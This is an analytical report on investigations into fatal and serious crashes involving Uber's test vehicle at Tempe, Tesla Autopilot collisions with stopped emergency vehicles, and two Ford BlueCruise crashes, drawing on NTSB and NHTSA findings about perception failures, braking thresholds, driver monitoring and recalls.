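Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) of more than 5 m/s³. At 5 m/s³, a car needs 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s², so the jerk limit alone would have kept the car from reaching its full permitted braking in the time left. Tempe police determined that the vehicle could brake harder than Uber's limit, at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road.

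During the one-second delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. IEEE Spectrum says the car alerted her when it began suppressing braking, but in the NTSB's timeline the alert came at the end of the delay, 0.2 seconds before impact.

If the hazard was still there after a second and braking within the two limits could prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car responded in this second way at Tempe.

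Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the delay because its experimental software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and it was concerned that the car would respond with extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake for an unavoidable crash, since that left the operator as almost the only protection.

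In the *Preliminary Report*, the NTSB relayed Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled at all under computer control, and put the threshold at 6.5 m/s². The final report corrected both points. Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona Pedestrian Crash*, passed on a report by the news site The Information that the software had detected Herzberg but decided "it didn't need to react right away". This suggests that the software identified a danger and delayed its response, which fits the timeline only for the last second or so. For the first four seconds, the software predicted no conflict.

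### Volvo's emergency braking

The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, an automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked whenever a person was driving and switched off when Uber's system took control, an arrangement that Volvo had made possible. The two companies told the NTSB that one reason for this was that Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The other reason was that the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

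Volvo later simulated how its City Safety system would have responded, using the car's recorded position and speed and 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have detected her at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver had not reacted, the car would have avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

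These are Volvo's results for its own product, and the model assumed that the sensors worked ideally. It therefore took for granted that the system would recognise a woman pushing a bicycle, which was much of the difficulty for Uber's software. According to the NTSB, City Safety's pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began.

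Physical tests give some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course using the same model of Volvo at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it, but the NTSB did not report how often each happened. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, had found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph, which is slower than the car was travelling at Tempe. The NTSB inferred from the simulations and tests that a standard XC90 might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and the evidence does not support a much stronger conclusion.

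Uber's software detected Herzberg from much farther away than the 50 metres in Volvo's model, but it identified the emergency 1.3 seconds later than City Safety would have warned of it in the simulation.

### Uber's changes and its re-run of the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then the software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking to soften an unavoidable impact. It had also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which cut the time to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to 0.35. City Safety now stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system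 would have priority over the brakes.

Uber reported that these changes had not increased false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph. The crash happened on a 45 mph road, where unnecessary hard braking is more dangerous, and the company had no comparable result for that speed.

When the NTSB asked what difference the changes would have made at Tempe, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new software detected Herzberg and correctly labelled her a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross into the car's path and started braking more than four seconds before impact. According to the NTSB's final report, this would have prevented the crash.

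The re-run is useful evidence that the car's sensors had collected enough information. The old software had first detected Herzberg from further away than 88 metres, so the gain came from interpreting the data better. But Uber ran the test itself, on a crash that its engineers already knew in detail. The September version included changes besides those to goals and tracking history, so the result does not show which change made the difference. The correct label alone might have accounted for much of the improvement.

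Mobileye, whose processor was in the Tesla at Williston, had published a cruder test eight days after the Tempe crash. Its chief executive described the test in a company post, Shashua (2018), *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts*. Mobileye ran its vision software on the dashboard-camera video, and the software detected Herzberg about one second before impact, according to Fox Business' *Uber pedestrian spotted with Mobileye software, company says*. The video was of poor quality and made the road look darker than NTSB investigators found it to be, so the test is weak evidence of how the software would have performed with a proper camera. By one second before impact, Uber's own system had already recognized the emergency.

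### The operator and Uber's safety culture

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her mobile phone distracted her throughout the trip. Streaming-service records showed that her account had been playing a television programme for the whole drive. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with one second left. The board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking.

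The board's list of contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its ineffective oversight of its operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture at the company. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's weak oversight of testing.

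At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving group had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their reviews caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

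After Williston, the NTSB had found that the Tesla's system was not designed to identify the crossing truck and did not do so. After Tempe, it also faulted the company, finding that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software, including the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for this. Uber's software, however, had no goal for a pedestrian who might cross away from a crosswalk.

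Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil claim out of court, as Ryan et al. note. The NTSB's only recommendation to Uber was that it finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. The board made no recommendation about how driving software should respond when it cannot classify an object consistently.

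## Autopilot collisions with stationary emergency vehicles

Eight weeks before the Tempe crash, a Tesla on Autopilot hit the back of a parked fire truck in Culver City, California. Nobody reported an injury. The crash was the earliest of 16 in which Teslas hit stopped emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. That series led NHTSA to investigate Autopilot for more than two and a half years, and the investigation ended in a recall of about two million cars.

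### The Culver City crash

At 8:40 a.m. on 22 January 2018, a 2014 Tesla Model S was travelling south in the carpool lane of Interstate 405. It had first-generation Autopilot hardware, like the car at Williston. Emergency services were responding to a collision on the northbound side, and a fire truck was parked diagonally across the southbound carpool lane, with a police car on the shoulder. Both had their emergency lights flashing.

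The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), which relied on data that Tesla downloaded from the car.

| Seconds before impact | Tesla's speed | Vehicle ahead in the lane | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 | Rising from 9 to 18 mph | First lead vehicle, 9 to 14 m ahead | Followed it |
| 7 to 4 | Steady at 21 mph | Second lead vehicle, gap shrinking from 45 to 33 m | Followed it |
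| 4 to 3 | 21 mph | Second lead vehicle moves into the next lane | Stopped registering a lead vehicle |
| 3 to 0.5 | Rising | None registered | Accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph |
| 0.49 | Still rising | Stationary object detected | Gave a visual and audible collision warning |
| 0 | 30.9 mph | Fire truck | Did not brake |

The acceleration was normal for cruise control that follows traffic. Once the lead vehicle had gone, the software registered an empty lane and began accelerating back to the speed the driver had set about five minutes earlier.

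The Tesla's speeds imply that the fire truck was roughly 35 to 45 metres ahead when the other vehicle moved aside. A car doing 21 mph can stop in about 15 metres with fairly gentle braking, so the Tesla could have stopped in time if its software had detected the truck promptly. When the warning sounded, less than 7 metres remained, and even immediate full braking would have needed about 10. Tesla's manual cautioned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle that came into view this way, "especially" above 50 mph. The Culver City car was going less than half that speed when the truck came into view.

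The system had some indirect evidence of a hazard. The closing gap implies that the second lead vehicle was averaging about 12 mph while the Tesla held 21 mph, and the lead vehicle then left the lane. An attentive driver might have wondered what it was avoiding, but vehicles in heavy traffic often slow down and change lanes without an obstacle ahead. The NTSB published no confidence scores, and its account gives no indication that the car detected the fire truck, even weakly, before the last half-second.

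The driver told investigators that he saw the vehicle ahead change lanes but never saw the truck. He had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel. A witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone or similar device. His phone records rule out a call or text but not the use of an app. Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes of the trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time.

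Autopilot did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel during the last 3 minutes 41 seconds before the crash. At highway speed behind another vehicle, the car would have displayed a reminder after three minutes, but the Tesla had slowed to below 25 mph, where the limit was ten minutes. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, a design that let him disengage from driving, and his use of the system against Tesla's guidance.

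### Why stopped vehicles are hard to detect

Engineers usually begin their explanation with radar, which measures how fast an object is approaching the car. The software subtracts that speed from the car's own speed to find how fast the object is moving over the ground. If the car is doing 70 mph, a vehicle ahead doing 60 mph approaches at 10 mph. A parked fire truck approaches at 70 mph, as do guardrail posts, bridge supports and sign gantries.

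Many car radars of that period measured height poorly or not at all. A sign 5 metres above the radar and 100 metres away is less than three degrees above the horizontal, so its echo can resemble that of a vehicle standing in the lane. Fixed roadside objects produce far more echoes than stopped vehicles do. Designers have therefore often made the software discard stationary echoes, or give them little weight unless a camera confirms them. A stopped vehicle is easier to detect if the radar tracked it while it was moving, because the system can keep following it as it brakes to a halt, but there is no such tracking history for a truck that was parked before it came into view.

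This explanation is a general one, and investigators did not establish it for Culver City. The NTSB wrote that stationary objects are a challenge for manufacturers, and that Tesla's emergency braking needed the radar and the camera to agree. It did not find that the car had received a radar echo from the fire truck and discarded it. Ford's rule for BlueCruise shows that at least one manufacturer designed its system to ignore some stopped vehicles, and Musk's comment about overhead signs suggests that Tesla did something similar. The explanation cannot apply to Teslas built without radar, and NHTSA later found the same kinds of crash across all of Tesla's hardware versions.

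The lead vehicle's role is much better documented. The driver described it as a large SUV or pickup, big enough to block much of the view ahead, and the car's data show when the lead vehicle moved away. Engineers call it a "cut-out" when a vehicle leaves the lane and exposes an obstacle that the following car has had no chance to track. The NTSB concluded that the system was "unable to immediately detect the hazard" after the cut-out, and that the short time in view made the threat harder to assess. The blocked view explains why the system did not detect the truck earlier, but not the further two and a half to three and a half seconds that passed after the truck was exposed.

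Other manufacturers' cars also had trouble with stationary vehicles. Euro NCAP evaluated ten models in 2018, and its tests included cut-outs. The NTSB reported that several performed inadequately in tests with stationary vehicles, but did not name the models.

Another explanation is that the perception model's training data may contain few similar scenes. In ordinary driving footage, most vehicles face along their lane, and the camera in the following car records them from directly behind. A fire truck parked at an angle shows part of its side and back. Flares and cones may stand around it, and its flashing lights change its appearance from one camera frame to the next. Such scenes are rare on the road, so they are likely to be rare in training data unless engineers collect them on purpose.

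Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent its system from classifying a vehicle as a target. This supports the explanation by showing that the design had a known weakness. But investigators had no camera data from the Culver City crash, so they could not test whether the truck's angle or lights had impaired the software's classification of it. Tesla later released software updates meant to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light, and NHTSA asked the company about them in October 2021. The Culver City crash happened in daylight, so poor detection of lights in the dark does not explain it.

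### NHTSA's review of 16 crashes

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, in August 2021. It initially covered eleven crashes reported since January 2018, the first of them in Culver City. Investigators then added six crashes and dropped one in which the struck police car had been parked out of traffic with its lights off. In June 2022 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, the more thorough stage of a defect investigation. It published its interim results in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022).

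Where video existed, a driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, or about 250 metres at 70 mph. Forward collision warnings sounded in most of the 16 crashes, but only "immediately prior to impact", and automatic emergency braking then intervened in about half. So in most cases the car detected something in its path before hitting it, but late, as at Culver City, though the agency did not publish the timing for each crash.

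On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the first impact. NHTSA did not explain what triggered this. The driver may have grabbed the wheel, emergency braking may have taken over, or the software may have reached some limit. A driver who has not been watching can do very little in a second. Disengaging that late does not keep a crash out of the agency's statistics. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a later letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked about every crash in which the system had been on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds.

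In all eleven crashes for which investigators had detailed records, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel before the collision. None of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, and only two had received a reminder to pay attention in the last five minutes. Culver City was presumably not one of the eleven, given what the NTSB found about that driver's hands. Most of these drivers were meeting the system's requirements and still did not respond to a scene that was probably in plain view. A sensor that detects pressure on the steering wheel cannot detect whether the driver is looking at the road.

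All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the roads Tesla intended Autopilot for. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, as the NTSB urged after the Williston crash, would therefore not have prevented them.

NHTSA also looked at 191 crashes of many kinds. It discarded 85 because another vehicle or other outside factor was involved or because there was too little information. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor appeared to be a driver who did not respond adequately. In about a quarter, it was the use of Autopilot in conditions that the manual warned about, such as rain, ice or roads with cross traffic.

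### What the count of 956 crashes can show

Before closing its investigation in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489. In some, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot had not been fully on, or the data were too poor to judge. Another 75 involved the test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver assistance system. In 145 of the 467 that remained, the car lost grip on a wet or slippery road. In 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering, apparently without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on.

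The other 211 were frontal collisions, in which the Tesla ran into a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these killed a total of 14 people. The frontal collisions include the emergency-scene crashes, the Warrenton collision and a March 2023 crash in North Carolina, in which a Model Y travelling at highway speed seriously injured a child getting off a school bus.

The agency studied 143 of the frontal collisions in detail, using video and vehicle logs where available. For 109 of them, it could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an engaged driver.

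| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share of the 109 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

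These figures are good evidence that many of the crashes were avoidable. They are much weaker evidence about perception, because they measure time from when a person could have seen the hazard and don't account for the cameras' view or the software's output. The software might have failed to detect a hazard that was visible for ten seconds, or detected it early and misjudged its path, or ignored it because of a rule. NHTSA described the frontal crashes as involving situations beyond Autopilot's abilities in "obstacle detection and/or forward path planning", which doesn't specify which of the two failed. The analysis doesn't count missed objects and misclassifications separately, or show how often a confidence score fell before impact.

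NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, describes the 211 collisions as ones that an attentive driver had time to avoid or make less severe. We would expect long viewing times in a group defined this way, so they cannot show how Autopilot performs with hazards in general. As with crossing trailers, the group also excludes cases where Autopilot braked correctly.

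The counts also can't be used to calculate a crash rate. That would require a reliable number of crashes and the number of miles driven with Autopilot on, and NHTSA found that Tesla was unaware of some crashes, including severe ones. Tesla's cars report a crash automatically only if they have a mobile signal and a working antenna, and the company largely receives data only when the impact sets off an airbag or a similar explosive-triggered device. In 2021, airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes that US police recorded.

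Tesla receives automatic crash reports, while most other manufacturers learn of crashes mainly when customers file claims, so a comparison could make Tesla's system look worse than theirs. NHTSA did not think this fully explained the difference. It examined the circumstances of each crash, such as how long the hazard was visible, and said it had not relied on a simple comparison of rates.

The same gaps weaken Tesla's own statistics. When the NTSB released its findings on Culver City, Tesla responded that its quarterly safety data showed drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance", as quoted by Fortune (2019). According to NHTSA, Tesla's published rates typically count only crashes that set off an airbag or similar device. Drivers also use Autopilot largely on highways, where crashes per mile are less frequent with or without it. Drivers using Autopilot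 may be safer, but Tesla's comparison cannot establish that Autopilot is the reason, and it does not measure how the system handles a stopped fire truck.

### Weak driver engagement as the defect

NHTSA had not identified a defect after the Williston crash. In 2022, however, it wrote that a driver's misuse of a system does not rule out a defect, particularly when the way the system works makes the misuse foreseeable. Under that reasoning, the agency could find a defect without showing that the cameras or radar had malfunctioned.

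In the closing document, NHTSA concluded that Tesla let Autopilot do a great deal on its own but had a weak system for keeping drivers engaged. The agency said this combination created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the car and what it could do. It compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier.

A driver who tried to adjust Autopilot's course met resistance, and a firmer push switched off the automatic steering. The other systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving at all. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot", which it thought suggested that the driver was not in control.

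The crash data support the finding, since many drivers failed to react to hazards they could have seen. But it allowed the agency to close the case without determining why the cars had failed to stop, much as the NTSB had done after Williston.

### The recall and the follow-up inquiry

Tesla filed the recall (23V838) on 12 December 2023. It covered all 2,031,220 Teslas built for the US market with any version of the automatic steering feature. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The company said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

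The remedy was an over-the-air software update. It made the attention alerts larger on the Model 3 and Model Y and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. It increased monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on, which is relevant to crashes like Delray Beach, where Autopilot had been on for ten seconds. It also tightened the attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways, and barred drivers from Autopilot for a week if the car had repeatedly switched it off because they were inattentive. An optional setting let drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With that setting on, overriding the steering also switched off the cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably and the driver was less likely to think Autopilot was still steering.

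These changes were meant to make drivers more likely to be watching the road, not to help the car detect a stopped vehicle sooner. Even if the remedy worked, the car would still make the perception error.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and, the same day, opened a recall query, RQ24009, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites crashes in updated cars and the results of the agency's preliminary tests. The letter NHTSA sent Tesla in May gives more detail. At its test centre, the agency had covered the driver-facing camera and compared cars with and without the update, but could not identify a difference in when the warnings began. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after release.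 It had issued separate updates for problems NHTSA had raised before the recall, including loss of grip on wet roads, without making them part of the remedy.

The letter lists 20 crashes in updated cars, nine of them frontal, which shows that the remedy did not eliminate the problem. The crashes occurred at a rate of four or five a month, compared with roughly 18 a month in the year or so to the end of August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 in the same three categories. The two rates are not properly comparable, because the later count was preliminary and cars had received the update at different times. To find out how much the remedy helped, the agency would need to know how far people had driven with Autopilot on before and after the update, and it asked Tesla for those figures.

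Tesla's first reply arrived on 1 July 2024. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), the company requested confidentiality for all of it, so there is no public version. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, had already accused the company of attempting "the least possible remedy" to find out how little NHTSA would accept, as quoted in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. The test with the covered camera gives his criticism some support, but without the mileage data nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can check how well the remedy worked.

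The update had reached 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, by the time Tesla filed the figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) in January 2026. These figures measure installation, not drivers' attention.

The recall query appears to be still open in late 2026, with no published conclusion, but NHTSA has not recently confirmed its status publicly. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to the US transportation secretary about 43 videos, identified by NBC News, that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Seventeen of the videos were from that year. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). NHTSA had run its own test with a covered camera more than two years earlier.

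## Two Ford BlueCruise collisions with stopped cars in 2024

Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es drove into stopped cars at more than 70 mph in early 2024, eight days apart, killing three people in total. Both were 2022 models using BlueCruise in hands-free mode. The NTSB found no braking or evasive steering by either car or driver.

These crashes show that the problem extended beyond Tesla. Each Ford had five radars and a forward camera. Each also had two safeguards that the NTSB had recommended to other manufacturers after Williston: software that limited hands-free driving to mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, and a better way of monitoring the driver than measuring pressure on the steering wheel.

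| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March, 3:16 a.m. |
| Lighting | Dark, with street lights over all lanes | Dark, with little direct light on the stopped cars |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (work zone) |
| Ford's speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Clear view along the road | 396 m, about 12 seconds | At least 160 m, about 5 seconds, but another car blocked part of it |
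| Automatic emergency braking | Switched on, never requested | Switched on, never requested |
| Sensor detections on record | None saved | Final two seconds |

### San Antonio

A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10. The NTSB could not determine why, although the Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit. The road was straight and dry. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, because a laboratory found a bulb filament that had stretched while hot, and police video shows a hazard light still flashing after the crash.

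Another driver came up behind the Honda 5 to 15 seconds before the collision and changed lanes to avoid it. Her car was too far ahead of the Ford to have hidden the Honda, so the NTSB ruled out a cut-out like the one at Culver City. Nothing is known to have blocked the sensors' view.

The Ford's driver was using the car's central screen to follow directions to a charging station. BlueCruise alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all."

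The module that should have saved the sensor data recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but its hazard lights were flashing afterwards, and the NTSB could not determine why the module recorded nothing. Two other modules recorded that emergency braking was switched on and that the car never requested it. In a footnote, the NTSB infers from this that the system did not detect a hazard ahead. That inference is weak, because the car in the Philadelphia crash also never requested braking, even though it had registered a stationary vehicle in front of it.

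### Philadelphia

A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra while the Elantra's driver was getting out and the Prius driver was standing beside it, and both men died.

The road curved gently to the right over a slight crest. The stopped cars were in view for less time because a Hyundai Genesis had been travelling ahead of the Ford in the same lane before swerving around them. The NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes, because the Ford's module saved data from only the last two seconds before the crash.

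The table shows which vehicle the combined camera and radar software registered ahead of the Ford. The distances to the Elantra are calculated from the Ford's recorded speed.

| Seconds before impact | Ford's speed (mph) | Distance to the Elantra | Vehicle registered ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71.1 | 64 m | Moving, 71 m ahead and 4.7 m to the right |
| 1.8 | 71.0 | 57 m | Moving, 71 m ahead and 5.1 m to the right |
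| 1.6 to 0.6 | 70.7 to 71.5 | 51 m to 19 m | None |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | 13 m | Stationary, 15 m ahead |
| 0.2 | 72.0 | 6 m | Stationary, 8 m ahead |
| 0 | 72.3 | 0 m | Stationary |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, by then in the next lane and just beyond the Elantra. For at least a second after that, the software registered no vehicle ahead, although the Elantra was in the Ford's lane and well within the module's 150-metre reporting range. When the software registered the Elantra, it correctly classified it as stationary. The Ford requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, and it is unknown whether the driver received it.

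The module also saved one low-resolution image per second from the forward camera. The image from one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 metres away and what appears to be a person beside it. But the camera software's threat reading stayed at "not detected" throughout, and the checks for problems such as a blocked camera gave normal results.

The NTSB thinks the late detection most likely came from the radar. If so, the radar registered a stopped car for the last 0.4 seconds while the camera software reported no threat. The camera software may have missed the Elantra altogether, or it may have detected a vehicle without classifying it as a threat.

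The much slower Genesis had just swerved out of the lane, which was some indirect evidence of danger. From the recorded distances and closing times, the NTSB calculated that the Genesis was doing 48 or 49 mph two seconds before the crash, while the Ford was doing 71. The NTSB considers the swerve a significant cue for a human driver, but BlueCruise is not known to have used such a cue. The Ford's speed rose slightly, from 70.7 to 72.3 mph, over the last 1.2 seconds.

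### A late detection, a threshold and a speed rule

In Philadelphia, the main recorded failure was that the software registered the stopped car too late. The NTSB assumes that a car like this can brake at 1 g on a dry road after a 0.2-second delay. By a rough calculation on that basis, the Ford needed about 58 metres to stop from 71 mph, so it would have had to start braking about 1.8 seconds before impact. Starting one second before impact would have cut the collision speed to about 50 mph, while starting at 0.4 seconds, when the software first registered the Elantra, would have cut it only to about 67 mph.

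Emergency braking did not act on that last detection because its confidence value was 0 and braking required a 5. The threshold suppressed a correct detection, but by that point braking would have slowed the car by only about 5 mph.

The gap before the detection is harder to classify. The Ford's software tracked several objects at once, but the module saved data only on the lead vehicle, the one ahead in the same lane. The published data do not show whether "no vehicle" meant that the sensors had missed the Elantra or that the software had an echo from it but had not accepted that echo as a vehicle in the lane.

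Ford also designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow, above 65 mph, for vehicles that the sensors had never detected moving. Both Fords were traveling faster than that, so emergency braking was the only automatic protection left, however well the sensors worked. BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph drivers could take their hands off the wheel while the cruise control ignored such vehicles. The owner's manual did not mention this rule.

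Emergency braking had no equivalent speed limit. According to the manual, it could detect stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum, although darkness might reduce its performance. But Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect current systems that combine radar and camera to be confident enough to brake, given the speed, the darkness, a stationary target and other vehicles manoeuvring nearby. They presented this as a limit of the industry's sensors, and Ford said its balance between missed hazards and false alarms was consistent with other manufacturers' practice.

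The tests of the time could not have exposed the problem. When these cars were built, NHTSA's ratings programme and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, tested emergency braking against a stopped car at no more than 25 mph. Euro NCAP tested it at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three programmes. The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond what the Fords' warning and braking systems could handle, but it did not test such systems at highway speed in the dark. It relied instead on Ford's account and the results of slower tests.

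The evidence supports fewer conclusions about the San Antonio crash. It is unknown whether emergency braking failed because the sensors missed the Honda or because the software detected it with too little confidence.

### How the drivers avoided further alerts

The drivers were the remaining fallback, and the driver-monitoring camera system classified both as attentive just before impact. BlueCruise gave an alert after a driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but looking back for as little as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In the last five seconds before impact, the San Antonio driver looked at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each time, and the car gave no further alert.

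Euro NCAP's current standard for driver monitoring also covers repeated glances away from the road. The system must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any thirty-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. By the NTSB's estimate, the San Antonio driver exceeded that total before he hit the Honda.

In Philadelphia, the driver was holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators recreated her position in a parked Mach-E and had a volunteer look directly at a phone held there. The system classified his gaze as on the windscreen whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera sat on the steering column and pointed at the driver's face, so a phone above it was out of view.

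### Probable causes and recommendations

The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to the driver's distraction, probably by the navigation display, and his overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the system's inability "to detect and respond to" the stopped car as a contributing factor. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to her distraction and overreliance on BlueCruise. Contributing factors were her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise.

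Oddly, the board cited a failure to detect the stopped car only in the crash without sensor data. In Philadelphia, its statement of cause focuses on speed, even though the module recorded the late detection. The board had reason to emphasize speed. At 45 mph, the driver would have had nearly eight seconds of clear road instead of five, and the car's warning and braking systems had performed well in tests at about that speed. The cruise control's rule about stationary vehicles also would not have applied.

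Ford's speed-limiting function could adjust the cruise speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise did not require drivers to use it. Drivers could also set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit, so the Ford could have entered the work zone at 65 mph even with the function on.

The board issued six new recommendations. It asked Ford to:

- keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and restrict how far drivers can exceed the speed limit;
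- improve the driver monitoring so that it detects repeated short glances and phones held in the line of sight.

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring with those abilities in all new Level 2 cars, and the US transportation department to issue guidelines for such systems, including maximum speeds based on what they can handle. In announcing its findings, the NTSB (2026) said drivers could switch off emergency braking during hands-free driving because there were no federal performance standards.

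The board did not ask Ford in any of the six recommendations to make its cars better at detecting stopped vehicles. It relied instead on a federal braking standard that NHTSA issued in May 2024, which most new cars must meet by September 2029. The standard requires a car to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including in the dark. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the standard does not specify how much they must slow the car. A system that braked only in the last half-second might therefore comply at the speeds of these two crashes while preventing very little harm.

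The other two recommendations to NHTSA would require new Level 2 cars to record how the system was operating and to notify the manufacturer of a serious crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio collision two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia collision after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford's routine data transmissions did not include whether the airbags had deployed.

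From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes to NHTSA under the rules for Level 2 systems, while Tesla reported 2,439, or about 85% of all such reports. Tesla's automatic crash reports probably account for much of the gap, so these counts are of limited use for comparing manufacturers.

In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked for standard crash data on automated systems. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a planned step towards requiring such data. The European Union already requires new cars to record the status of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

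### NHTSA's investigation

NHTSA opened its own BlueCruise investigation on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the Autopilot case. By then, it had confirmed that BlueCruise was on immediately before both fatal collisions. In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can request a recall.

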